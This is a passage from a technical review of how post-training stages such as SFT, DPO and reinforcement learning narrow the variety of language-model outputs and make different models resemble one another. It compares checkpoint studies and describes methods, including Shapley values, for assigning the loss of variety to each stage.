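Multiplying exponents makes sense only if successive stages favour the same answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this for SFT with metaphors. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general instruction examples, plus 30 metaphors to teach the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 concerned the five topics they later tested. The fine-tuned model had a clear favourite comparison for four of those topics, so the favourites must have come from somewhere other than the metaphor examples.

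They then added one metaphor for each tested topic and trained again. The comparison in the added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers if the model already preferred it, but in 1% to 12% if it was the model's sixth most common comparison. When the added metaphors compared the topics to food (for example, time to a sandwich), the model did not learn the comparison at all. Much like sharpening, a small amount of fine-tuning strengthened common answers more than rare ones.

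With enough repetition in the training set, SFT can replace a model's most common answer with a new one, not just make the existing one more frequent. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, yet in their own follow-up the food metaphor for time took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Commercial SFT sets have far more examples than theirs, and a pattern can easily occur more than seven times.

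The most common metaphor in the Llama base model's outputs was not always the most common one after post-training. The base model's most common metaphors also depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained metaphors about nature, the model's metaphors shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. A base model may have several likely answers to a request, and the assistant's style may determine which of them the later stages make more likely.

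Later post-training stages appear to change outputs less. Fortier and colleagues ranked 100 prompts by how similar a model's answers to each prompt were, using four Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation between consecutive post-training checkpoints was 0.870 to 0.994, so the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same ones after DPO and RLVR. This fits the idea that later stages concentrate probability on answers that were already likely after SFT. But a prompt could keep its rank while its most common answer changed, and some prompts produce similar answers at every stage because their wording is restrictive.

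### When narrowing makes models resemble one another

The same arithmetic applies to homogenization between models. If two models both have the example's proportions of 40:30:20:10, the chance that one answer from each matches is 30%, the same as for two answers from one of them. After three stages with an exponent of 1.5 each, it is 52%. If the second model instead has the opposite ranking, 10:20:30:40, the chance of a match falls from 20% to 4% over the same three stages. Stages that make each model more repetitive by the same amount can therefore make two models more alike or less alike, depending on their initial rankings.

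For any two models, the chance of agreement is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²) − ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The first part is the average of the two models' own collision probabilities, and the second depends on how much the models differ. The probability that two models give the same answer cannot exceed the average probability that each repeats its own. Narrowing the models' outputs raises that limit, but how close they come to it depends on whether they favour the same answers.

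Base models have the same most common output for some prompts but not for others. Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models with an assistant-like opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", followed by the start of a metaphor. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 in 76%. At these rates, completions from OLMo 3 and Qwen3 would match at least 65% of the time, and those from Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 at most 24%. For doubt, a shadow was the most common comparison in all three models, at 51%, 30% and 37%. Further sharpening would therefore make all three more alike on doubt but make Llama 3.1 less like the other two on time.

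### What *Artificial Hivemind* measured

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known evidence of similarity between finished models. In its main comparison, 25 models each answered 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as requests for a social media motto or a description of phone cases. Each model answered every request 50 times at T = 1.0 with top-p 0.9. The average cosine similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average similarity between one model's own answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

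For each request, another test selected the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250. These came from about eight models on average. Some answers overlapped word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a phone-case description with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto.

These results cannot be compared directly with the 52% in the example, because a cosine similarity of 0.82 does not mean that two models give the same answer 82% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline does not account for all of their similarity. The count of eight models is also hard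 to interpret. It would be 1 if every model's answers were completely separate from the others', and about 22 if the answers were thoroughly mixed.

Neither study compared models before and after post-training, so neither can show which stage made them similar. *Artificial Hivemind* leaves the cause open and lists pretraining data, alignment and contamination among the possibilities. Its best-known prompt asks for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the answers from 43 of the study's open models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 4.5% a thief, the image that dominated in two of the three base models. This complicates the idea that assistants just give their base models' favourite answers more often. It is not a direct test, because the prompts and models differed, but it suggests that post-training or the choice of prompt can give models a shared favourite that their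 base models did not obviously have. The river may also be a human favourite, but neither study has a reliable sample of human answers.

### More alike in content, less alike in form

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested three years of model releases on the same 100 requests and a standard creativity test. Diversity, measured by embedding similarity, fell significantly, which they interpret as possible convergence between models.

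*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed result using 25 measures. It compared five open model families, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more similar on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less similar on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but a measure that matches individual sentences rose by 9.6%. The sentence measure also correlated better with people's judgements of similar meaning (0.61, against 0.42 for embeddings). The releases differed in size and design, so these trends do not isolate the effect of post-training.

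Qiu and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching stages. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Sentence matching and shared wording also showed convergence, but the models' use of headers and their opening and closing phrases grew further apart. DPO can evidently bring the content of two models' answers closer together even when they start from different base models. But the Allen Institute for AI built both pipelines, and its models may converge more than models from competing developers.

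Part of such a fall can occur without the models moving towards each other. The formula for agreement has a counterpart for cosine distance, in which the average distance between two models equals the average distance within them plus a term for the separation between their average answers. Across 18 current models, Qiu and colleagues found an average distance of 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models. On these figures, variation within models accounts for 0.101 of the between-model distance, and separation for only 0.075. If post-training reduces the variation within models, the between-model distance falls even when the separation stays the same.

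### What checkpoint data could confirm or refute

Researchers could test these derivations by taking a fixed set of equally good answers of similar length and computing each answer's probability at successive published checkpoints. Pure sharpening multiplies the log-odds of every pair by the same number, so a plot of later log-odds against earlier ones should be a straight line through zero with a slope above 1. In the four-answer example, one stage raises the odds to the power 1.5, which changes the odds of A against B from 1.33 to 1.54 and the odds of A against D from 4 to 8. A reward would instead add a different amount to each pair's log-odds, and new SFT examples could push the slope below 1. If the earlier log-odds predicted the later ones poorly, the stages would be changing which answers are most likely, and multiplying exponents would be the wrong model.

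If the effects saturate, the next stage should remove the most entropy from prompts where the current checkpoint has clear favourites but still gives other answers fairly often. Entropy should change little on prompts where the answers are almost equally likely or one answer already dominates. If DPO removed the same share of entropy from all three kinds of prompt, saturation would not explain why it removes little from an already narrow model. Researchers would need one set of samples to sort the prompts and another to measure the entropy lost, because otherwise chance alone would make extreme prompts appear to move towards the average.

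If training is repeated with a fixed reward, the log-odds of a better-rewarded answer should grow by the same amount each round. They should level off if the reference policy keeps some weight on the original model. Levelling off without that weight would suggest that training was not reaching its optimum or that the reward had changed.

Post-training should also increase agreement between two models on prompts where their base models have the same most common answer, and reduce it where those answers differ. If agreement rises on both kinds of prompt, that would suggest the later stages have something in common, such as overlapping SFT data, similar preference labels or the same teacher models.

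## What do measurements at successive checkpoints show?

Researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training. In 2023, Robert Kirk and co-authors reported that RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT alone. A year later, O'Mahony and co-authors traced mode collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. Karouzos and colleagues also cite later work attributing repetitive stories to DPO and a narrower range of reasoning to SFT. Testing these claims requires checkpoints from every stage, but Yang and colleagues point out that most model releases, including Llama 3, lack them. In the few pipelines with public checkpoints, researchers can give the model from every stage the same prompts.

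### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 has the fullest record. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks ranged from summaries and code to stories and contested questions about values. They removed the reasoning text before scoring, so the results describe only the final answers. The table gives the embedding distance at each checkpoint as a percentage of the base model's, for all 15 tasks and for six of them.

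| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% | 62% | 39% | 34% | 93% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 30% | 21% | 33% | 80% | 27% | 26% | 71% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 40% | 32% | 38% | 91% | 28% | 26% | 103% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 30% | 61% | 82% | 45% | 95% |
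| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34% | 21% | 21% | 93% | 45% | 33% | 99% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 25% | 22% | 22% | 35% | 24% | 22% | 95% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% | 38% | 37% | 51% | 42% | 37% | 100% |

Think fell to 38% at SFT and hardly moved afterwards. DPO removed four points and reinforcement learning returned them.

Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and raised the average from 38% to 62%, a gain of 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues list this stage as a loss of 38 points, which is correct as a comparison with the base model. DPO then removed 23 points and reinforcement learning removed five.

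The choice of starting point also affects the paper's main conclusion, that Think's diversity collapses at SFT and Instruct's at DPO. Instruct lost the most diversity at DPO when measured from the Think SFT checkpoint, but when measured from the base model, it lost more at SFT than at DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories and contested values. The conclusion fits much better for tasks such as news summaries, where Instruct still had 80% of the base model's diversity after SFT but only 27% after DPO.

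Instruct's SFT left Instruct with more variety than Think on 13 tasks and less on two: general requests from real users and instructions with checkable formatting rules. On contested values, SFT recovered only ten points.

RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, and its six versions kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety. The version trained on coding rewards kept 88%, and the one trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99%. These figures don't show that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because the training may have changed most of these models very little. On school maths, they answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model. A code version trained for longer is a stronger test, because its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from under 2% to 67%. Its programs were still 7% more varied than the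 base model's by embedding distance, but that figure includes failed programs, so it doesn't measure how varied the working ones were.

### SFT and DPO in other pipelines

SFT also caused the larger drop in branching factor in a public RLHF pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. Yang and colleagues measured it on a story-writing task, where it fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT. Either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used for RLHF, then lowered it to 2.17. The minimum branching factor is 1, so SFT removed 56% of the amount above that, and DPO or PPO removed 13% of what remained.

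In OLMo-2, an earlier family from the Allen Institute for AI, the stage that reduced branching factor more differed between the two model sizes. SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, while SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and Yang and colleagues think the training recipes may also have contributed.

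*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model through RLVR as well. It used a language model to estimate how surprising each new answer is, given the earlier answers to the same prompt. If the tenth answer is easy to predict from the first nine, the set has little variety. Across 300 prompts with ten answers each, variety fell at SFT, DPO and RLVR. The researchers preregistered these three comparisons, and all were statistically significant. This is good evidence that every stage reduced the variety of this model's answers, though it doesn't establish which stage had the largest effect.

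Poems from Tülu 3 70B became much less varied after SFT and again after DPO. When Zhang and colleagues asked for continuations of poems, the average embedding distance was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The absolute drop was larger after SFT, but each stage roughly halved the distance.

Liu makes the strongest case against DPO, concluding that it causes the collapse while SFT preserves diversity. The evidence comes from Zephyr, an assistant built from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. On 200 factual questions, the single-cluster rate was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

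These percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. Even if the three questions that collapsed after SFT were all among the eight that collapsed after DPO, a paired test of the difference would give p = 0.06. The average number of groups per question is more informative, and it fell about equally at the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO. Liu reports that both drops are statistically significant. The data therefore fit the view that complete collapse onto one answer is rare before DPO, but they don't support the view that SFT leaves variety unchanged.

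The same test showed little lasting narrowing in Tülu 3 8B. The average number of answer groups per question fell from 9.46 to 9.02 after SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR, which Liu did not test separately. Only one of the 200 questions ended with all its answers in a single group.

### Narrowing within a prompt and across prompts

Part of the dispute may come from measuring two kinds of variety. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave its base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints the openings of 3,353 human stories, 3,023 of them from *The New Yorker*, and sampled five continuations of each opening from each checkpoint. They then used an encoder that represents style separately from content.

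In the same model, with the same *New Yorker* stories and the same encoder, SFT caused most of the narrowing across prompts and DPO caused most of the narrowing within a prompt. Across different stories, the base model's style varied 6.03 times as much as the human authors'. SFT reduced this to 0.84 times the human level, and DPO reduced it to 0.49. Among the five continuations of a single opening, SFT removed only 17% of the base model's variance, while 57% to 63% was gone by the DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

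A likely explanation is that an opening already limits the style of what follows, so the base model's style can vary widely between stories while its continuations of any one opening stay fairly similar. If SFT makes the model write every story in the same style, most of the variation between stories disappears, but the variation among continuations of the same opening changes much less. The final checkpoint did write in nearly the same style whatever the source. The style distance between *New Yorker* stories and the other two collections was as high as 0.61 in the human originals, but no two collections were more than 0.01 apart in the model's continuations.

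The SFT figures also reflect a change in prompt format, because the base model received the raw opening while the later checkpoints received an instruction in the chat format. This change does not affect the comparison between SFT and DPO.

Li and colleagues also measured how unevenly each story moves between topics. Human stories often stay with one subject for several sentences and then change abruptly. The unevenness score was 0.105 for people, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, so SFT and DPO lowered it by about the same amount. Variation within a story can fall this way even if the model's stories remain quite different from one another.

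The next table shows the results. Percentages are shares of the base model's score, except for poems and single-cluster rates, where they are the scores themselves.

| Source | Model and task | Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | Embedding distance | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | Embedding distance | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
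| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, 15 tasks | Embedding distance | 100% | none | none | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, stories | Branching factor | 100% | 58% | 37–46% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo-2 13B, stories | Branching factor | 100% | 85% | 60–63% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues | RLHFlow pipeline, stories | Branching factor | 4.05 | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.17 with PPO instead of DPO |
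| *I've Seen How This Goes* | OLMo-2 7B, general requests | Surprise given earlier answers | highest | lower | lower again | lowest |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B, poems | Embedding distance | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% | no figure |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B, factual questions | Single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | none |
| Liu | Zephyr 7B, factual questions | Groups per ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | none |
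| Liu | Tülu 3 8B, factual questions | Single-cluster rate | 0.0% | 0.0% | not separate | 0.5% |
| Liu | Tülu 3 8B, factual questions | Groups per ten answers | 9.46 | 9.02 | not separate | 9.31 |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B, across stories | Style variance (human = 1) | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B, within one opening | Style variance | 100% | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

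The ranges for OLMo-2 depend on whether the reported percentage reduction in branching factor from DPO is relative to the base model or the SFT checkpoint.

### Differences due to the measure

The measures that gave conflicting results for Think's finished stories also conflict stage by stage. The table adds the scores Karouzos and colleagues report after SFT and DPO.

| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
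|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Entailment-based diversity | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| N-gram variety | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

SFT caused nearly all the loss of variety measured by embedding distance. N-gram variety rose after both SFT and DPO, then fell slightly after reinforcement learning. The entailment score barely changed at any stage. N-gram variety does not always conflict with the other measures, though. *I've Seen How This Goes* found that OLMo-2 had lost variety whether measured by n-grams, embedding distance or the surprise measure.

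Liu also measured entropy per token, which fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. DPO therefore reduced entropy more than twice as much as SFT did, whereas the two stages had reduced the number of groups in Zephyr's answers equally. In the RLHFlow pipeline, a token-level measure showed a much larger effect from SFT than from DPO. Token-level measures therefore do not consistently support one side of the dispute.

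A count of groups among ten answers is also too coarse to detect some losses. If a question has 100 equally likely answers, ten draws produce an average of 9.6 different ones. If training halves the possible answers to 50, ten draws still produce an average of 9.1. That drop is about as large as Tülu 3 8B's at SFT, which looks negligible in the table. The base models in these tests scored between 9.28 and 9.46 out of 10, so SFT may have removed a lot of variety without changing the count much. DPO would then appear more important only because it lowered the scores into the range where the count is sensitive.

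### Differences due to task, size and recipe

The stage that reduces diversity most can vary by task, even for the same model and measure. On contested values, Instruct lost 65% of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 11 points at DPO. On common misconceptions, it lost 8% at SFT and another 48 points at DPO. A study that tested only one of these tasks could have identified either stage as the main cause, depending on the task. Karouzos and colleagues also observe that Think's SFT reduced diversity more on easy maths than on hard maths. It left 36% of the base model's diversity on school maths, where 92% of answers were correct, and 54% on competition geometry, where half were correct. Task difficulty does not explain the even larger loss on contested values, where there is often no correct answer.

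The results show no clear pattern by model size. DPO mattered more in the larger OLMo-2 model and within each opening in the 32-billion-parameter story study. But in Tülu 3 70B, the largest model in the table, SFT caused the larger absolute loss. That model also lost half of its remaining diversity after SFT, while the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model recovered most of the little it had lost. Size may be part of the reason, but one study used poems and embeddings and the other used short factual answers and letter pairs. Nobody has tested both sizes on the same task with the same measure.

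The recipe probably explains more of the difference between Zephyr and Tülu 3 8B, because Liu gave both the same questions and used the same grouping rule. Both recipes set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.1, so it cannot be the cause. Zephyr's developers used one preference dataset with about 60,000 pairs. Tülu 3's developers used data from several domains, corrected for raters' preference for longer answers, and added RLVR. The two assistants also came from different base models, so the comparison doesn't show which of these choices protected variety.

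A May 2026 comparison of 17 models on 24 features of style found no evidence that RLHF made things worse (p > 0.25). This is weak evidence about the RLHF stage, because the comparison matched base models with instruction-tuned models instead of SFT checkpoints with their RLHF successors. A model can also use a feature, such as a punctuation mark, just as often on average while its answers to each prompt become more alike. The result is therefore compatible with the losses at DPO in the other studies.

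### Saturation

The Olmo 3 results fit the saturation prediction well. DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct and by four in Think, which was less diverse to begin with. Instruct also lost a larger share of its pre-DPO diversity, 37% compared with 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs have narrowed, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so the training signal is weak.

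The two DPO stages used the same pool of prompts, however, but different preference data. The Instruct dataset had about 260,000 preference pairs, compared with about 200,000 for Think, and it also included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Some of the extra narrowing could come from this additional data.

Comparing tasks within Instruct avoids that problem, since the DPO data is the same for all of them. On the six tasks where Instruct still had more than three quarters of the base model's diversity after SFT, DPO removed an average of 45 points, or about half of what remained. On the other nine tasks, it removed an average of nine points, or about a fifth. School maths is a clear exception, since DPO raised its diversity from 61% to 82%. The SFT score is used both to group the tasks and to calculate their losses at DPO, so random error in that score would exaggerate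 the pattern. That error is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because most tasks had 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts.

Think and Instruct finished close together, at 38% and 34%, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a common floor. But the two results are not independent, because Instruct was trained from Think's SFT checkpoint and both models used the same DPO prompts and reinforcement learning method. Scores can also fall further in other models. For poems from Tülu 3 70B, the score fell to 24% of the base model's.

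Those poems also show that the amount of diversity already lost does not determine how much the next stage removes. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B had 46% of its base model's diversity on poems, and Think's average was 38%. DPO then removed 48% of the remaining diversity from Tülu 3 and 11% from Think. The sharpening formula allows for such differences because the loss depends on how unequal the probabilities of the remaining answers are. A stronger DPO stage for Tülu 3 would also produce this difference, and none of these studies measured the probabilities needed to distinguish the two explanations.

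### Reinforcement

Reinforcement means that a stage removes more variety after another stage than it would have removed from the base model alone. OLMo-2 13B lost more variety at DPO than at SFT, and so did the 32-billion-parameter OLMo within each opening, but a larger second loss does not establish reinforcement. Sharpening stages of equal strength could produce this pattern, and so could a weak SFT stage followed by a strong DPO stage. Distinguishing these explanations would require running the same DPO stage on the base model, which none of these studies did.

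Olmo 3 comes closest to such a test for reinforcement learning, because its developers applied it to the base model and to both DPO checkpoints. The base model lost 7% of its diversity, Instruct lost 13% of what remained after DPO, and Think gained 12%. On school maths, the base model lost 5% and Instruct lost 45%. We would expect Instruct's larger losses if SFT and DPO made reinforcement learning remove more diversity, but the training also differed. Most of the RL-Zero versions, which were trained from the base model, learned from a single type of reward, and the general version had its own mix. Think's gain also shows that reinforcement learning does not always remove more diversity from a model that has already been through SFT and DPO.

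### Reopening

The checkpoints most clearly support the prediction that a later stage can restore variety. Instruct's SFT raised the average from 38% to 62%, and its DPO stage added 21 points on school maths. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO and RLVR together recovered about two thirds of the groups lost at SFT. A pipeline can therefore lose less variety overall than it loses at its worst stage.

Reinforcement learning gives Think a smaller but fairly consistent gain, of at least one point on 12 of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, without a KL penalty, the model can recover good answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. This explanation fits maths and code best, where correct solutions can be identified and rewarded. But the largest gain, 11 points, was on news summaries, which have no single correct answer for a program to check, and there was no gain on school maths. Some of the increase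 may be a side effect of training on other tasks.

Repeated preference training also narrowed a model less than the formula for a fixed reward suggests. In the RLHFlow pipeline, iterative DPO preserved some of the branching factor that ordinary DPO removed. The formula may not apply, because iterative DPO collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, which can change the reward between rounds.

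Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to these fresh answers and the updated reference policy, which could expose the model to answers that a fixed dataset rarely includes. They call DPO and PPO offline methods, in contrast to iterative DPO. But PPO normally trains on the model's own fresh answers too, and it narrowed this model's outputs as much as ordinary DPO did. If their explanation is right, new preference labels or a new reference policy probably matter more than new answers alone.

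The effect of a stage also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 70B to write several poems and give the probability of each, diversity stayed at about 30% across the post-training stages. SFT still reduced diversity from the base model's 45.4%, but DPO no longer halved it.

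## How can a share of the loss be assigned to each stage?

Checkpoint studies measure how varied a model's answers are after each stage. To conclude, for example, that SFT caused most of the loss of variety, a researcher must also choose which models to compare and what scale to measure the loss on. The same data can support different conclusions depending on these choices.

In the formulas below, V(S) is the variety of a model that has gone through the set of stages S. V(none) is the base model's variety and V(all) is the finished model's, so the loss to divide is V(none) − V(all).

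### Subtracting successive checkpoints

The simplest method charges each stage with the drop that occurred while it ran:

loss at stage i = V(stages 1 to i−1) − V(stages 1 to i)

Comparing the checkpoints from before and after each stage needs no training if the developer has published them, and the differences always add up to the total loss. The stage-by-stage figures from Olmo 3, OLMo-2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr are all comparisons of this kind.

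A stage's share of the loss can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Poems from Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4% before SFT, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. In percentage points, SFT accounts for 24.6 of the 34.6 lost, or 71%. But SFT divided the score by 2.18 and DPO divided it by 1.93, so their proportional effects were similar. Taking natural logarithms of these factors gives amounts that can be added, 0.78 for SFT and 0.66 for DPO, and SFT's share is then 54%.

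| Pipeline | SFT's share in points | SFT's share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 71% | 54% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks, measured from the base model | 58% | 44% |
| RLHFlow, stories (branching factor) | 90% | 87% |

For Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT accounts for 58% of the loss and DPO for 35% when the loss is measured in points, but the shares are 44% and 43% when it is measured in logarithms. The choice of scale hardly matters for RLHFlow, because DPO's effect there was small on both. Points suit stages that each remove a fixed amount, and logarithms suit stages that each remove a fixed fraction of what remains. We can't tell from a single pipeline's scores which description is right, because each stage ran only once, from one starting point.

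The Tülu 3 split also depends on how the base model was prompted. Zhang and colleagues used instructions for their writing tasks, such as a request for a poem of a certain length that starts with a given line. If the base model received these instructions, some of its 45.4% may come from text that is not a poem. If it received only the opening line, the drop at SFT includes the effect of changing the prompt. In either case, SFT's share is probably too high. If these effects accounted for ten of the base model's points, SFT's share would be 59% in points and 45% in logarithms, and DPO would become the larger cause on the logarithmic scale.

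SFT's share also depends on the measure used. Calculated from Zephyr's scores in Liu's tests, SFT's share of the change is 51% by the number of answer groups, 38% by the single-cluster rate and 30% by entropy per token.

It is also easy to attribute an earlier stage's losses to a later one. Liu writes that DPO retained 66% of token-level entropy, but that figure compares the DPO checkpoint with the base model, so it includes the effect of SFT. Compared with the SFT checkpoint, DPO retained 74%.

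Shares stop being useful when the total loss is small or a stage restores variety, and the amounts themselves are then easier to interpret. Tülu 3 8B lost 0.44 answer groups at SFT and regained 0.29 afterwards, so SFT's share of the final loss is 293%. Olmo 3 Instruct has a similar problem if we include the Think model's SFT, which is part of its actual training path. That stage accounts for 94% of the final loss, Instruct's own SFT for −36%, DPO for 35% and reinforcement learning for 8%.

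### Removing one stage

A stronger method trains the pipeline again without one stage and compares the result with the full pipeline:

effect of stage i = V(all except i) − V(all)

A developer deciding whether to drop a stage needs this figure. It takes more compute because every later stage has to run again. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, removing SFT means rerunning the other two stages, and removing DPO means rerunning reinforcement learning. Removing reinforcement learning requires no extra training, because the DPO checkpoint is already the model without it. That makes three extra training runs in total, and a pipeline with five training stages would need ten.

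The effects of removing each stage separately do not have to add up to the total loss. Suppose either of two stages would, on its own, make the four-answer model give A every time. Removing one stage changes nothing, because the other still makes the model give A every time. Each stage is then assigned a zero share of the loss, although together they removed 2.60 effective answers.

Comparing Olmo 3's RL-Zero models with Think is close to a removal test, but RL-Zero omits both SFT and DPO. The RL-Zero models kept 55 points more of the base model's diversity than Think did, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that difference is due to each stage. Some of it may also be due to the reinforcement learning stages, which used different training data.

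Removing SFT also affects the choice of preference data, because developers often collect preference pairs from the SFT checkpoint. Reusing those pairs keeps the data constant, but they may look nothing like the base model's own answers. Collecting new pairs is closer to what a developer would do without SFT. The two choices could give different results.

### Crossing all the stages

A factorial design tests every combination of stages, so researchers can measure interactions, or how much one stage's effect depends on another. The earlier top-p example has two factors, the cut-off and training (two sharpening stages).

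| Effective number of answers | No cut-off | Top-p 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| After training | 2.80 | 1.90 |

Training removes 0.80 effective answers without the cut-off and 0.99 with it, so the interaction is 0.19. Subtracting in the usual order, with training first, assigns 47% of the total loss to training and 53% to the cut-off. Subtracting the cut-off first assigns 58% to training and 42% to the cut-off, so the order determines which stage looks more important.

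The main effect of a stage is its average effect over all combinations of the others:

main effect of i = average of [V(S) − V(S with i)] over every set S that leaves out i

Each stage can be included or left out, so n stages have 2ⁿ combinations. Three training stages have eight, and a fully published pipeline already provides the base model and three checkpoints. The other four combinations need one training run each, which is only one more run than the removal method needs. Five training stages would need 26 extra runs. Including sampling settings and chat formats adds combinations but requires no more training.

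Whether two stages interact also depends on the scale. If SFT and DPO each always halved a score, they would interact when the loss is measured in points, because whichever came second would have less to remove, but not when it is measured in logarithms.

### Averaging over orders

Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, use the same 2ⁿ measurements to produce shares that add up. Imagine switching the stages on one at a time and recording how much variety each removes when its turn comes. A stage's Shapley value is its average loss over all possible orders:

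φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S) − V(S with i)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out stage i, and |S| is the number of stages in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the stages in S come before i. These orders are only used to divide the loss, and every model in the calculation still goes through its stages in the normal training sequence, so nobody has to run DPO before SFT.

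The three identical sharpening stages described earlier show how the methods differ. The table gives each stage's charge in effective answers.

| Method | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Sum | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Removing one stage | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 3 |
| Factorial main effect | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 4 |
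| Shapley value | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 4 |

Subtraction makes the third stage look 50% stronger than the first, although all three do the same thing. Shapley values give the stages equal shares that add up to the whole loss. Changing the scale would also work here, because each stage multiplies the sharpening exponent by 1.5. Subtracting logarithms of the exponent therefore gives each stage exactly a third of the total.

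The Tülu 3 poems work the same way if we assume that SFT and DPO would each keep the same fraction of the score regardless of which ran first. DPO alone would then have lowered the base model's score from 45.4% to 23.6%, and adding SFT would have removed another 12.8 points. SFT's Shapley value is the average of 24.6 and 12.8, or 18.7 points, which is 54% of the loss, the same share as when the loss is measured in logarithms. So SFT's 71% share reflects its running first as well as the strength of its effect. Nobody has tested the assumption on this pipeline, which would require running DPO on the base model.

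The Olmo 3 results are enough to calculate part of reinforcement learning's Shapley value. Reinforcement learning removed seven points of diversity on average when applied to the base model, and added four when applied to Think after SFT and DPO. Each of these comparisons has a weight of one third, so together they contribute one point of loss. The missing comparisons, after SFT alone and after DPO alone, have a weight of one sixth each. Even if reinforcement learning removed ten points in both, its Shapley value would be only 4.3 of the 62 points that Think lost. This calculation treats reinforcement learning on the base model (RL-Zero) and in Think as the same stage, which is only roughly true because their rewards and prompts differ.

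Shapley values can be a poor guide to decisions. In the earlier case where either of two stages was enough to leave only answer A, each stage is assigned 1.30 of the 2.60 answers lost. This divides responsibility reasonably, but a developer who dropped one stage to regain 1.30 answers would regain none. Shapley values also average over pipelines that nobody would release, such as those that apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

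### The impact score

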